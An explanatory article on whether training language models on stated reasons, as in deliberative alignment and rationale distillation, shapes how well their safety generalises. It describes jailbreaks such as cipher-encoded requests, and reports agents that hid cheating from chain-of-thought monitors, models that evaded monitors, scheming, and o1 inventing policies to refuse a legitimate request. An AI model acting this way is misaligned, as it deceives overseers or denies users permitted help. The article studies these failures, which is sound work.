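# Training AI Models on Stated Reasons for Safe Behavior: Whether the Reasons Shape What Is Learned

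## What it means to train a model on its reasons

Large language models are programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train them on a large body of text and then train them further on how to answer people. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches a model to decline requests for harmful help while still helping with everything else. In the simplest form of safety training, the examples show only the right behavior. Newer forms add a reason for refusing or complying, and the model learns to produce the reason along with the answer. Developers hope this will help the model also behave well in situations the training data doesn't cover.

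In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained several open models on requests such as "Research ways to make counterfeit money." A developer could pair that request with at least three replies. The shortest is a bare refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Training on many such pairs is called refusal training, which *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most common approach to safety. A longer reply opens with the same sentence and then explains that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties and a ruined reputation.

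The other option puts the reasons before the refusal. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought before its answer, and developers often hide that text from the user. For the counterfeiting request, the model might use its chain of thought to note what the user wants, recall a rule against helping people break the law, and conclude that it should refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced a way of training models to reason over written safety rules, gives a real example from the reasoning model o1. A user encoded a question about untraceable payments in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question, identifies the trick, and works through the policy on illicit behavior. The user sees only the refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

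Developers can train toward such replies in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply the reply, and training makes each of its tokens more probable given the tokens before it. An explained refusal contains many more tokens to learn from than a bare refusal, which has only a dozen or so that are nearly the same every time, and most of the tokens in an explained refusal concern the request. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

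"Reasoning" has different meanings in this literature. OpenAI uses it for the chain of thought, while *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the explanation that the user reads. The training data for that paper's main comparisons had the hidden chain of thought switched off. "Rationale" covers a stated reason in either place.

### Two questions

Adding rationales might give a model a broader disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. A thousand refusals without reasons fit many rules equally well, such as refusing to assist crimes, refusing whenever certain words appear, or refusing anything that sounds unpleasant. In May 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed training models on documents about their intended behavior, it made the same point that demonstrations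 don't fully specify the intended generalization. A rationale could narrow the choice of rules. Researchers test this by comparing a model trained with rationales against one trained without them.

The other question is whether the content of the rationales causes the difference. The useful comparison holds the action fixed and varies the reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues came close to this with Claude Sonnet 4. They generated scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it refrained. Training on these lowered the rate of misconduct on similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. They then sampled new responses using extra prompt instructions that drew out more open discussion of ethics and values, and deleted those instructions before training. Training on the best version of this data lowered the rate to about 3%, although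 the AI system behaved correctly in both sets of transcripts.

Training on rationales could help even if their content doesn't matter, since any long and varied text about the request might help as much. In that case, a developer should add rationales but needn't worry much about whether they are good. If the content does matter, a bad rationale attached to a correct refusal could do damage that no check on the final answer would catch.

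### What counts as more general

Researchers can't observe a disposition directly, so they measure behavior. They often measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks and report it as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests. The training worked mainly on requests like those in the training data. Plain harmful requests succeeded 3.5% of the time afterward, while similar requests succeeded 50% of the time when the attacker put them in the past tense, 58% in a cipher-style attack, and 92% when the attacker added a persuasive argument.

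Attack resistance alone is not enough, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes false refusals as refusal generalizing too far, from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them. One of Kim and Kim's models, for example, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. A second measure therefore counts how often a model answers harmless questions that contain alarming words.

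Kim and Kim's experiment shows that the two measures can give conflicting results. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal sentence alone, the refusal sentence followed by a rationale, or the rationale alone.

| Training reply | Harmful answers to jailbreak-style prompts (Llama / Mistral) | Harmless but alarming questions answered (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 25% / 27% | 48% / 56% |
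| Refusal sentence, then rationale | 21% / 16% | 39% / 49% |
| Rationale only | 20% / 15% | 71% / 75% |

Adding a rationale after the refusal sentence made both models harder to attack, but also made them refuse more harmless questions. Only the models trained without the refusal sentence improved on both measures. This pattern has exceptions. A Qwen model resisted attacks about equally well under all three conditions. When Kim and Kim raised the number of safety examples to 2,048, the Llama model trained on refusal sentences alone answered 16% of the harmless questions, while the one also trained on rationales answered 35%. Whether reasons help therefore depends on the outcome measured and the training condition used for comparison.

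The most demanding measure is how a model behaves in a setting that its training never covered. For models trained in conversation, the obvious case is autonomous tool use, where the model sends emails, changes records or moves money instead of just writing about it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to a forbidden tool call in the matched version. The 10% figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions were also worded differently, naming specific tools, so the gap isn't purely an effect of having tools, but a refusal in chat is still weak evidence of what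 a model will do when it can act.

Training a model to refuse in text can sometimes carry over to its tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. In three cases the refusals carried over to the decision to call a tool, and the models still made at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. The same method gave no clean result on other models, and each model had only one training run.

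How closely a test resembles the training data matters as much as the score. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training one copy of a model on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems and another on material about badly behaved ones. The copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, and that result alone would have looked like a success. But they scored about the same on most of the conversation tests, and the average difference across the tool-use tests was not significant.

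### Rival explanations

Even a broad improvement does not show that rationales caused it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of RL on traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare into ordinary training. Their model beat a baseline with the same starting point and the same amount of RL compute on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The method did not center on added rationales, though one of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking. Four alternative explanations for broad improvement recur in experiments on rationales.

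One possible explanation is that explained refusals are longer. They give the model more tokens to learn from, and perhaps any extra text would help. Kim and Kim tested this by keeping only the first sentence of each rationale, which made the replies about as long as a refusal sentence. The Llama model still answered 74% of the harmless questions, so length does not explain that result. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran a related test on multiple-choice questions with GPT-2, a small early language model. They put meaningless filler tokens where the rationale would go. Adding up to about eleven of these tokens improved accuracy, but no amount matched real rationales.

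Extra computation at run time is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model trained on chains of thought still writes them when tested, while a refusal-trained model answers at once, so the first may do better simply because it reasons before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many cases attack success fell toward zero when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, with no training against the attacks tested. The exceptions included ambiguous requests, where attackers kept finding phrasings that the rules did not clearly forbid. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust to some attacks, but reduced robustness when the attacker could see the reasoning.

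The content of the reasoning can still matter despite these results. Zaremba and colleagues used models that already knew the relevant policies, and they credit the extra computation only with helping a model apply its rules to strange cases. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives a more direct comparison for a tool-using Qwen model. When the model had a general-purpose thinking block but no explicit safety checks, it refused less often under attack and more attacks succeeded.

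Another model, often a stronger one, usually writes the rationales, and the student may pick up this teacher's general habits along with its arguments. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, combined seven teachers with six students and found that the student's safety depended on the teacher, though not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. The natural control is to use one teacher for both sets of replies, as Wang and colleagues did when they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the bare refusals as well as the reasoned ones.

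A shared teacher may not be enough, because of an effect called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers can then acquire the love of cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student sometimes acquires a related trait instead. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, and prompting the teacher is enough to produce it. Kutasov and colleagues used a similar setup, in which a Claude model under extra instructions wrote training data for a Claude model. Their data was about ethics, so it is probably more plausible that the student learned from what the text said. But the design alone can't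 separate the effect of the arguments in the rationales from the effect of whatever else the instructions left in the text.

The last alternative explanation is tone, which had a large effect in Kim and Kim's work. When they put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, in front of every rationale in the rationale-only data, the share of harmless questions that the Llama model answered dropped from 71% to 44%. The model seems to learn a fixed opening as a reflex, whatever the opening says. Replacing the standard refusal sentence with 15 differently worded ones recovered part of the loss, bringing the share up to 55%. So some of the apparent benefit of reasons comes from varying how replies begin.

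The content of the rationales also mattered. Kim and Kim compared rationales that named the requested act ("counterfeiting money is illegal") with near-identical ones that referred only to "this kind of behavior." The specific version raised the share of harmless questions answered from 66% to 80%, but also slightly increased harmful answers. Because the two versions barely differ in tone and length, this is a better test of content than the comparison with bare refusals.

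### Reasons in training and reasons at run time

A rationale can affect a model's behavior both during training and at run time. Training on it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to everything afterwards. At run time, a rationale already in the text can influence the tokens that follow it. If the explanation comes after a refusal, it cannot have caused that refusal, so any benefit must have come through training. A chain of thought written before the refusal could have helped in both ways.

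Wadhwa and colleagues separated the effect of training on rationales from the effect of reasoning before answering by changing where the rationale appeared in the training data. GPT-2 scored 63% on a set of commonsense questions after training on answers alone, 67% with rationales before the answers, and 71% with rationales after them. In the last case the model gives its answer before writing any reasoning, so the rationales improved the model without playing any part in its decisions at test time. These were small models and easy questions, some distance from safety training, but the same logic applies there.

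Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether training on such reasoning shaped what it learned are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the other. If a researcher deletes a model's chain of thought and the model still refuses, the refusal did not require that text, but training on such text may still have taught the model to refuse. If editing the chain of thought changes the answer, the decision depended on the text. That result does not establish whether training on rationales gave the model a broader disposition than training on refusals without reasons would have.

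Training a model to reason and giving it a guideline in the prompt can also work together. Wang and colleagues attacked their 8-billion-parameter models with PAIR, a method that uses one language model to devise attacks on another. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the refusal-trained model and 68% of the time against the model trained to reason. When the researchers added a prompt guideline addressing the invented roles and scenarios behind most of the successful attacks, the success rate stayed at 96% for the refusal-trained model but fell to 14% for the model trained to reason.

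## How deliberative alignment and rationale distillation work

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, trains a model to recall safety guidelines on its own, so they don't have to go into the prompt every time. The method starts from a safety specification, which states how a model should behave and sometimes why. OpenAI presented the method as a remedy for two weaknesses in earlier safety training: models had to answer instantly, even when a request was hard to judge, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labeled examples.

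### From specification to trained model

OpenAI began with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It collected safety-related requests and sorted them into categories. For each request, it put the specification for its category into the system prompt, the block of instructions before a conversation, and had the model write a chain of thought and an answer. OpenAI also used the prompt to instruct the model to consult the specification and decide whether to comply or refuse, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper about the later model GPT-5.

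OpenAI then used a reward model to score the results against the specification and kept the high-scoring ones. It deleted the specification from the prompts and ran SFT on the remaining examples, so the model learned to reproduce both the chain of thought and the answer from the request alone.

In the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) call the deletion step context distillation, which means generating training data with an instruction in the prompt, then removing the instruction before training. Suppose *x* is the request, *s* the specification, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer. The starting model, with the specification in its prompt, produces *c* and *y* with probability *p*(*c*, *y* | *s*, *x*). SFT then raises *p*(*c*, *y* | *x*), the probability of producing the same *c* and *y* without the specification. Since the chains of thought refer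 to the specification, the model can predict them well only if its parameters hold the relevant rules. People write the specification, but they don't have to write the reasoning or the answers.

Deliberative alignment is one form of rationale distillation, which means training a model on rationales written by another model, or by the same model under special instructions. OpenAI trained its starting model on rationales that the model itself had written with the specification as its special instructions.

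The last stage is RL. The same reward model, which again has access to the specification, scores the model's final answers. According to Guan and colleagues, this stage uses a lot of computing power and teaches the model to think more effectively.

### What the reward model sees

The reward model does not score the chain of thought during RL. Scott Alexander notes in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an early 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI selected chains of thought only during the fine-tuning stage. OpenAI also left the chain of thought unscored in RL for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues explain that the scores depend only on the prompt and the final response.

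The reason not to reward a model's chain of thought is that the model can learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers added a check on the chain of thought to the reward for AI agents that were cheating on their tasks. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate and stopped revealing their intent in the chain of thought.

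Leaving the chain of thought unscored also limits what RL can teach about reasons. RL rewards only the answer, so a muddled or irrelevant rationale earns full reward if the answer is right. RL therefore favors sound reasoning only to the extent that it leads to better answers, and the content of the specification enters the model's reasoning mainly through SFT.

It also doesn't fully protect the chain of thought. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, describes models that learned to obscure their reasoning even though only their outputs were monitored during training. One explanation it offers is that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may learn to make everything it writes look safe.

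### The encoded request

In the cipher example, o1 recalls the specification even though the prompt no longer includes it. The user sent an encoded question with instructions to complete the request in plain text without printing the decoded message. In the chain of thought that OpenAI published, the decoded question comes from someone who runs a pornography site and wants a payment method that the police can't trace.

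o1's chain of thought first classifies the request as "disallowed or borderline disallowed." It then applies the policy, reasoning that running such a site might be legal but that wanting to hide from the police suggests illegal activity, so the request counts as seeking help with wrongdoing. It next considers the instruction to answer in plain text. Because following this instruction would mean giving the forbidden advice, o1 concludes that the user is trying to trick it and refuses.

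Throughout the published excerpt, the reason for refusing is that a policy forbids the answer. The excerpt contains nothing about who might be hurt or what the policy is for. This kind of rationale is closer to a citation than to an argument, and a model could become very good at citing rules without learning their purpose. Whether that happens depends largely on the specification, since developers can also write explanations or worked cases into it.

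### How it differs from constitutional AI

Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, also starts with written principles and relies mainly on a model to apply them. The model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of the principles, and a model later uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better. The training data includes the revised answers and the judgments but not the principles, so the finished model does not need to recite them.

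For the payment question, constitutional AI would train a model on the request and a good refusal. Deliberative alignment would also train it on the reasoning for finding and applying the relevant rule. OpenAI argues that without such reasoning, the model loses the knowledge in the specification and has to infer the rules from examples. Alexander describes deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought, because it adds careful thinking to the older method of training a model to pick the best choice.

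The contrast applies to constitutional AI as Anthropic first described it. In the 2026 experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude on explanations of ethical choices, which makes the two companies' approaches more similar.

### What the first results showed

OpenAI's first results are for o1, which newer models have long since replaced. In the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) compared the o1 family with GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought. StrongREJECT tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The score here measures how safely a model responds to the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Its score is the share of questions the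 model answers.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safety under the strongest jailbreaks | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, share handled safely | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| XSTest, share of harmless questions answered | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

o1 resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-4o, but it reduced false refusals only slightly, partly because GPT-4o already made few. OpenAI also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 combined jailbreak resistance with willingness to answer harmless questions better than the other models did. o1 did not improve on every test in the system card. When requests included images, it answered 96% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but it also gave unsafe answers more often, at about 4% compared with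 1%.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasons, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in too many other ways. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale RL to reason about problems of all kinds, and o1 thinks before every answer, which can improve safety by itself. OpenAI also taught o1 to prioritize OpenAI's instructions over those of developers and users. o1 inherited OpenAI's earlier refusal training too, so the comparison doesn't separate training on reasons from training on refusals. Other factors also seem to affect safety scores within the o1 family, since the smaller o1-mini beat o1 by 11 points on StrongREJECT, although OpenAI credits deliberative alignment for the whole family's safety.

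Guan and colleagues got closer to an answer with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. They found that SFT on the chains of thought gave the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, and that RL then refined this reasoning. They also reported strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike the training data, and suggested that the method trains models to be "right for the right reasons." The ablations support the weaker claim that both stages help. Removing the SFT stage removes both the example answers and the reasoning, so it can't show which of them mattered.

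### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI later used the method for o3, and Yuan and colleagues describe a case where it failed. They asked o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. When the question read like an engineering problem, o3 answered in full. When a blunter version asked for the same information, o3 cited a weapons policy in its chain of thought and refused. The published excerpt of its reasoning about the engineering version goes straight to the calculations and mentions no policy. This is only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that whether o3 consulted the rules depended on how a request was phrased, which training on rationales was supposed to make less likely.

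Yuan and colleagues blame the training goal, which focused on when to refuse rather than on what would make an answer unsafe. For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the SFT recipe but had the model choose between a direct answer, an answer limited to a safe level of detail, and a refusal with a brief rationale and some alternatives. In RL, the reward is *h* × *s*, where *s* measures the response's safety from 0 to 1 and *h* measures its helpfulness. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward, even if it is helpful, and a bare refusal gets little. Transparent, well-reasoned refusals get a higher helpfulness score, so training directly rewards GPT-5 for making its visible rationales look good, which it doesn't do for the chain of thought.

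To test the new approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model trained the new way was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Both were reasoning models, so the experiment is evidence that the choice of rules and rewards matters, but it doesn't show whether the reasons matter.

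OpenAI has also applied the method beyond refusals. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a specification against scheming, which means secretly working toward a goal that the developer or user didn't intend. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding important information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they had gotten better at recognizing tests. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't show whether the drop came from the reasons or just from practice in behaving openly.

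These results come from particular tests, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public version of its rules for model behavior, says that the company's released models do not yet fully reflect it. The chain of thought may also be becoming less reliable as a check. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra models could evade monitors of their chain of thought, mainly in tests that told them to try. Astra was still less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

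### Open versions with a separate teacher

OpenAI did not release its training data, and other researchers have built their own. Three weeks before OpenAI's paper appeared, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) described using prompts, SFT and RL to get ordinary models to reason about safety before answering. Most open versions since then have used a stronger model to write the reasoning.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe the process in detail in *STAR-1*. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm and had GPT-4o assign each request to the categories it fit. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then received each request with the matching policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o scored each result on whether it was safe, whether it used only the relevant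 rules, and whether its reasoning was logical and agreed with the answer. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and from these the researchers selected a balanced set of 1,000.

They trained five open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on this set, using SFT and no RL. DeepSeek had made these models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, so they already imitated their teacher. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The average safety score across four tests rose by 40 percentage points, while scores on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tests fell by about one point.

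Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained both reasoning models and ordinary ones on the answers alone, with the chains of thought removed.

| Model | Safety score before training | After training with chain of thought | After training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 36% | 90% | 54% |
| Reasoning, Qwen 7B | 45% | 93% | 79% |
| Reasoning, Llama 8B | 56% | 95% | 90% |
| Ordinary, Qwen 1.5B | 82% | 94% | 95% |
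| Ordinary, Qwen 7B | 81% | 94% | 98% |
| Ordinary, Llama 8B | 85% | 91% | 98% |

The chains of thought helped the reasoning models a lot, though less as the models got bigger. The ordinary models also improved with the chains of thought, but they improved more without them. These results fit a simple explanation, that each model learns best from data in the format it already uses. They fit less well with the idea that the improvement came mostly from the arguments in the rationales, which would be expected to help both groups. Wang, Tu and colleagues offer a version of the format explanation for the ordinary models, suggesting that the unfamiliar style of reasoning disrupted the models' existing safety habits.

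In another of their comparisons, models trained on 1,000 examples with middling scores from GPT-4o ended up about 12 points less safe than models trained on 1,000 with top scores. This seems closer to a test of the reasoning itself, but GPT-4o graded the answers as well as the reasoning, so worse answers could account for some or all of the gap.

Training on harmful requests alone also made the STAR-1 models refuse many harmless questions, a familiar problem. When the researchers added harmless requests with similar wording, two of the models answered 78% of the XSTest questions, up from 69%, but their average safety score fell from 94% to 90%.

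Later work has changed other parts of the method. In Answer-Then-Check, Cao, Xu and colleagues train a model to draft an answer in its chain of thought and then judge whether the draft is safe to show. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SFT alone gives unstable results when the data is noisy or poorly suited to the student, and that too much SFT damages reasoning ability. It therefore argues for adding RL, as OpenAI did. Pathmanathan and Huang trace some of the unsafe behavior that remains after training to the student's base model.

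### Early reactions

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomed the method for everyday safety. A model that stops to consider what the user is really asking can easily spot most jailbreaks. But he pointed out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests targeted models that don't reason, and that attackers would adapt.

He objected to making it the main strategy for aligning more capable models. A model can learn every detail of a set of rules and still not follow them as their authors would want, and he feared that OpenAI was coming to treat alignment as avoiding technical violations. He also worried that AI systems both write the reasoning used in training and judge the results. If the starting model had bad goals, he argued, the process could entrench them, and human checks at the end would catch only the problems people can recognize. He compared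 the method to telling someone to slow down and consult the manual, which works if that person already agrees with you about what is right and the manual reflects it.

o1 provided a mild example of what can go wrong with rule-following. A user asked it for help with a study plan for a university application. In its chain of thought, o1 decided that this would be a form of academic cheating, treated that as forbidden, and refused. OpenAI had no such rule. When OpenAI searched about 102,000 chains of thought from the o1 family for signs of deception, it found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but in those cases the model had learned to consult a policy without learning what the policy was.

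Guan and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems could develop their own goals and reject the limits people set. They defend precise rule-following by arguing that it builds skills for aligning models with any policy, including policies much more important than the current ones.

Alexander was more interested in whether the chain of thought is real. He recalled a history teacher who made students write reflections on their homework and graded the reflections, so everyone wrote about seeking out original sources while using Wikipedia. A more capable model might likewise treat its chain of thought as another piece of work to get right. But he considered the chain of thought "load-bearing" because models at the time couldn't think as well without it. This is good evidence that o1 needed its chain of thought to decode the cipher, but weaker evidence that the sentences about policy led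 to the refusal, since a model could need to write out the decoding without needing to write out the policy.

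## Why stated reasons might or might not shape learning

Psychologists have long studied how people change when they have to account for their own conduct. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), Leon Festinger argued that people feel an unpleasant tension, or dissonance, when an action conflicts with their beliefs or desires. They can't take back the action, so they often change the belief. Elliot Aronson, a student of Festinger's, called this process "self-justification."

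The theory makes the odd-sounding prediction that a mild threat will have a longer-lasting effect than a severe one. A severe threat gives a child an obvious reason to leave a toy alone, so the child needs no other. After a mild warning, a child who leaves the toy alone has less of a reason, and may make up for it by deciding that the toy wasn't much fun anyway.

### The forbidden-toy experiments

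Aronson and Carlsmith tested this on 22 preschool children in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (1963). Each child ranked five toys. The experimenter put the child's second favorite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry and would take all his toys away for good. Every child went through both versions some weeks apart, and none touched the forbidden toy. Then they ranked the toys again.

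| Condition | Toy rose in the ranking | No change | Toy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Experimenter took the toy away, no threat | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Toys that the children couldn't have usually became more attractive, and the mild threat seems to have counteracted this. But the sample was small, and the rankings came right after the test.

In *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (1965), Freedman gave schoolboys a mild or a severe warning not to play with an expensive robot, then left them alone with it and some duller toys. Nearly all of them obeyed. About six weeks later, a different adult let the boys play with anything in the room. Around a third of the mildly warned boys played with the robot, compared with at least two thirds of the severely warned ones. Severity made little difference later for boys who had heard the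 same warnings but had the experimenter in the room the whole time. The result therefore depended on the boys having resisted the robot while nobody was watching, as well as on the wording of the warning.

Lepper's *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973) bears most closely on broad dispositions because it later tested children with a different kind of temptation. Weeks after the first test, children who had left a toy alone under a mild threat were less likely to falsify their scores in a game than children who had left it alone under a severe threat.

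Bem's *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) offers an alternative to dissonance. It holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. A boy who remembers ignoring the robot after a weak warning may conclude that he doesn't care for robots, or that he is the sort of boy who follows rules. This explanation doesn't require him to feel any tension. In *Dissonance and the Pill* (1974), Zanna and Cooper found evidence that tension does play a role. Students who wrote essays against their own views changed their attitudes much less if they had taken a harmless pill that they believed would make them tense, presumably because they blamed the pill for their tension.

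Later evidence has weakened the case for dissonance. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 4,898 people in 39 laboratories wrote short essays. Some argued against their own position after the experimenter stressed that they were free to decline, and others did so with little sense of choice. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in the people who felt free, since they can't blame the experimenter. The study found no significant difference between these two groups, but people who had argued against their own position did differ in attitude from people who had written about something neutral. The study didn't repeat the forbidden-toy experiments, but those rest on the same idea, that people change more when there is less outside pressure to explain their behavior.

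### The analogy with training

If this idea applies to language models, a model that gives a reason for refusing would come to act on that reason in other situations, just as the children in Lepper's study continued to show restraint in a new game. The comparison has some serious weaknesses.

The adults in the toy experiments withheld a good reason so that the children would have to find their own. In rationale training, another model usually writes the reason, or the developer elicits it with a special prompt. A reason supplied this way is more like the severe threat, which gave the children a sufficient outside reason to obey. Taken literally, dissonance theory might even predict that training on refusals without reasons would change a model more than training on explained ones.

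Ordinary training also has no equivalent to the mildness of the threat. In SFT, the size of an update depends on how low a probability the model assigned to the text and on settings such as the learning rate. The update doesn't get smaller because the stated reason is considerate or larger because it is harsh.

Self-perception applies to language models a little better because it requires only an inference from conduct. A language model makes a similar inference when it uses what a text suggests about its writer to predict how the text will continue. But earlier training examples affect a model only through its parameters, so it can't remember having refused a request and look back on that conduct as Freedman's boys could.

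The replication by Vaidis and colleagues still found that people who composed arguments ended up with different attitudes, whether or not they felt free to decline. This may be the closest match to rationale training, which also makes a model produce arguments. The similarity is a reason to test for a comparable effect in models, but it is hardly evidence about what will happen.

### Where the training signal goes

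The mathematics of SFT gives a firmer starting point. Let *x* be the request, *c* the reason and *r* the refusal. Training lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. The loss has a different form for each kind of reply:

| Training reply | Loss |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −log *p*(*r* \| *x*) |
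| Reason, then refusal | −log *p*(*c* \| *x*) − log *p*(*r* \| *x*, *c*) |
| Refusal, then reason | −log *p*(*r* \| *x*) − log *p*(*c* \| *x*, *r*) |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a refusal is a single token and the untrained model refuses a certain harmful request 20% of the time, so *p*(*r* | *x*) = 0.20. If a paragraph on why the request is dangerous comes before the refusal, the probability might rise to *p*(*r* | *x*, *c*) = 0.95. The loss on the refusal token is 1.61 nats without the reason and 0.05 nats with it.

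Training also has a smaller direct effect on the refusal when a reason comes first. A model scores every candidate token before picking one, and training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to that token. This factor is 0.80 for the bare refusal and 0.05 for the refusal that follows a reason, or one sixteenth as much.

The pressure has only moved to the reason, though this may look like the mild threat. If the reason is 60 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of about 50%, the total loss on those tokens is about 42 nats. Some of that loss is noise, because nobody could predict which of several equally good wordings the training text will use, and the updates toward different wordings largely cancel out over many examples. Even so, most of the useful signal trains the model to produce the reason.

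Learning to produce the reason can by itself change how often the model refuses. Suppose the model writes a safety reason with probability *q*, refuses 95% of the time after writing one, and refuses 5% of the time otherwise. Its overall refusal rate is then 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*). The starting rate of 20% corresponds to a *q* of about 17%. If training raises *q* to 90%, the model refuses 86% of the time, although the link from reason to refusal hasn't changed.

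Training a model to produce reasons has the advantage of drawing on what it already learned in earlier training about what is illegal or dangerous. A model that has learned to produce the reason "this would help someone commit fraud" can apply it to a kind of fraud that the safety data never mentioned. Training on refusals alone has to connect each new request to the refusal more directly.

It is also vulnerable to disguised requests. If an attacker's disguise lowers *q* to 30%, the refusal rate drops to 32%, even though the model still refuses 95% of the time when it sees the problem. o3's answer to the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question looks like this kind of failure, because the published reasoning never reached a policy.

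When the reason follows the refusal, the refusal token has the same loss as in a bare refusal, 1.61 nats. But training on the reason can still affect the refusal, because both depend on the same parameters and the same internal representation of the request. A model can better predict an explanation of why counterfeiting is harmful if its representation of the request already encodes the harm. That information can then also influence whether the model refuses. This could explain the GPT-2 result of Wadhwa and colleagues, in which rationales placed after the answer helped more than rationales placed before it.

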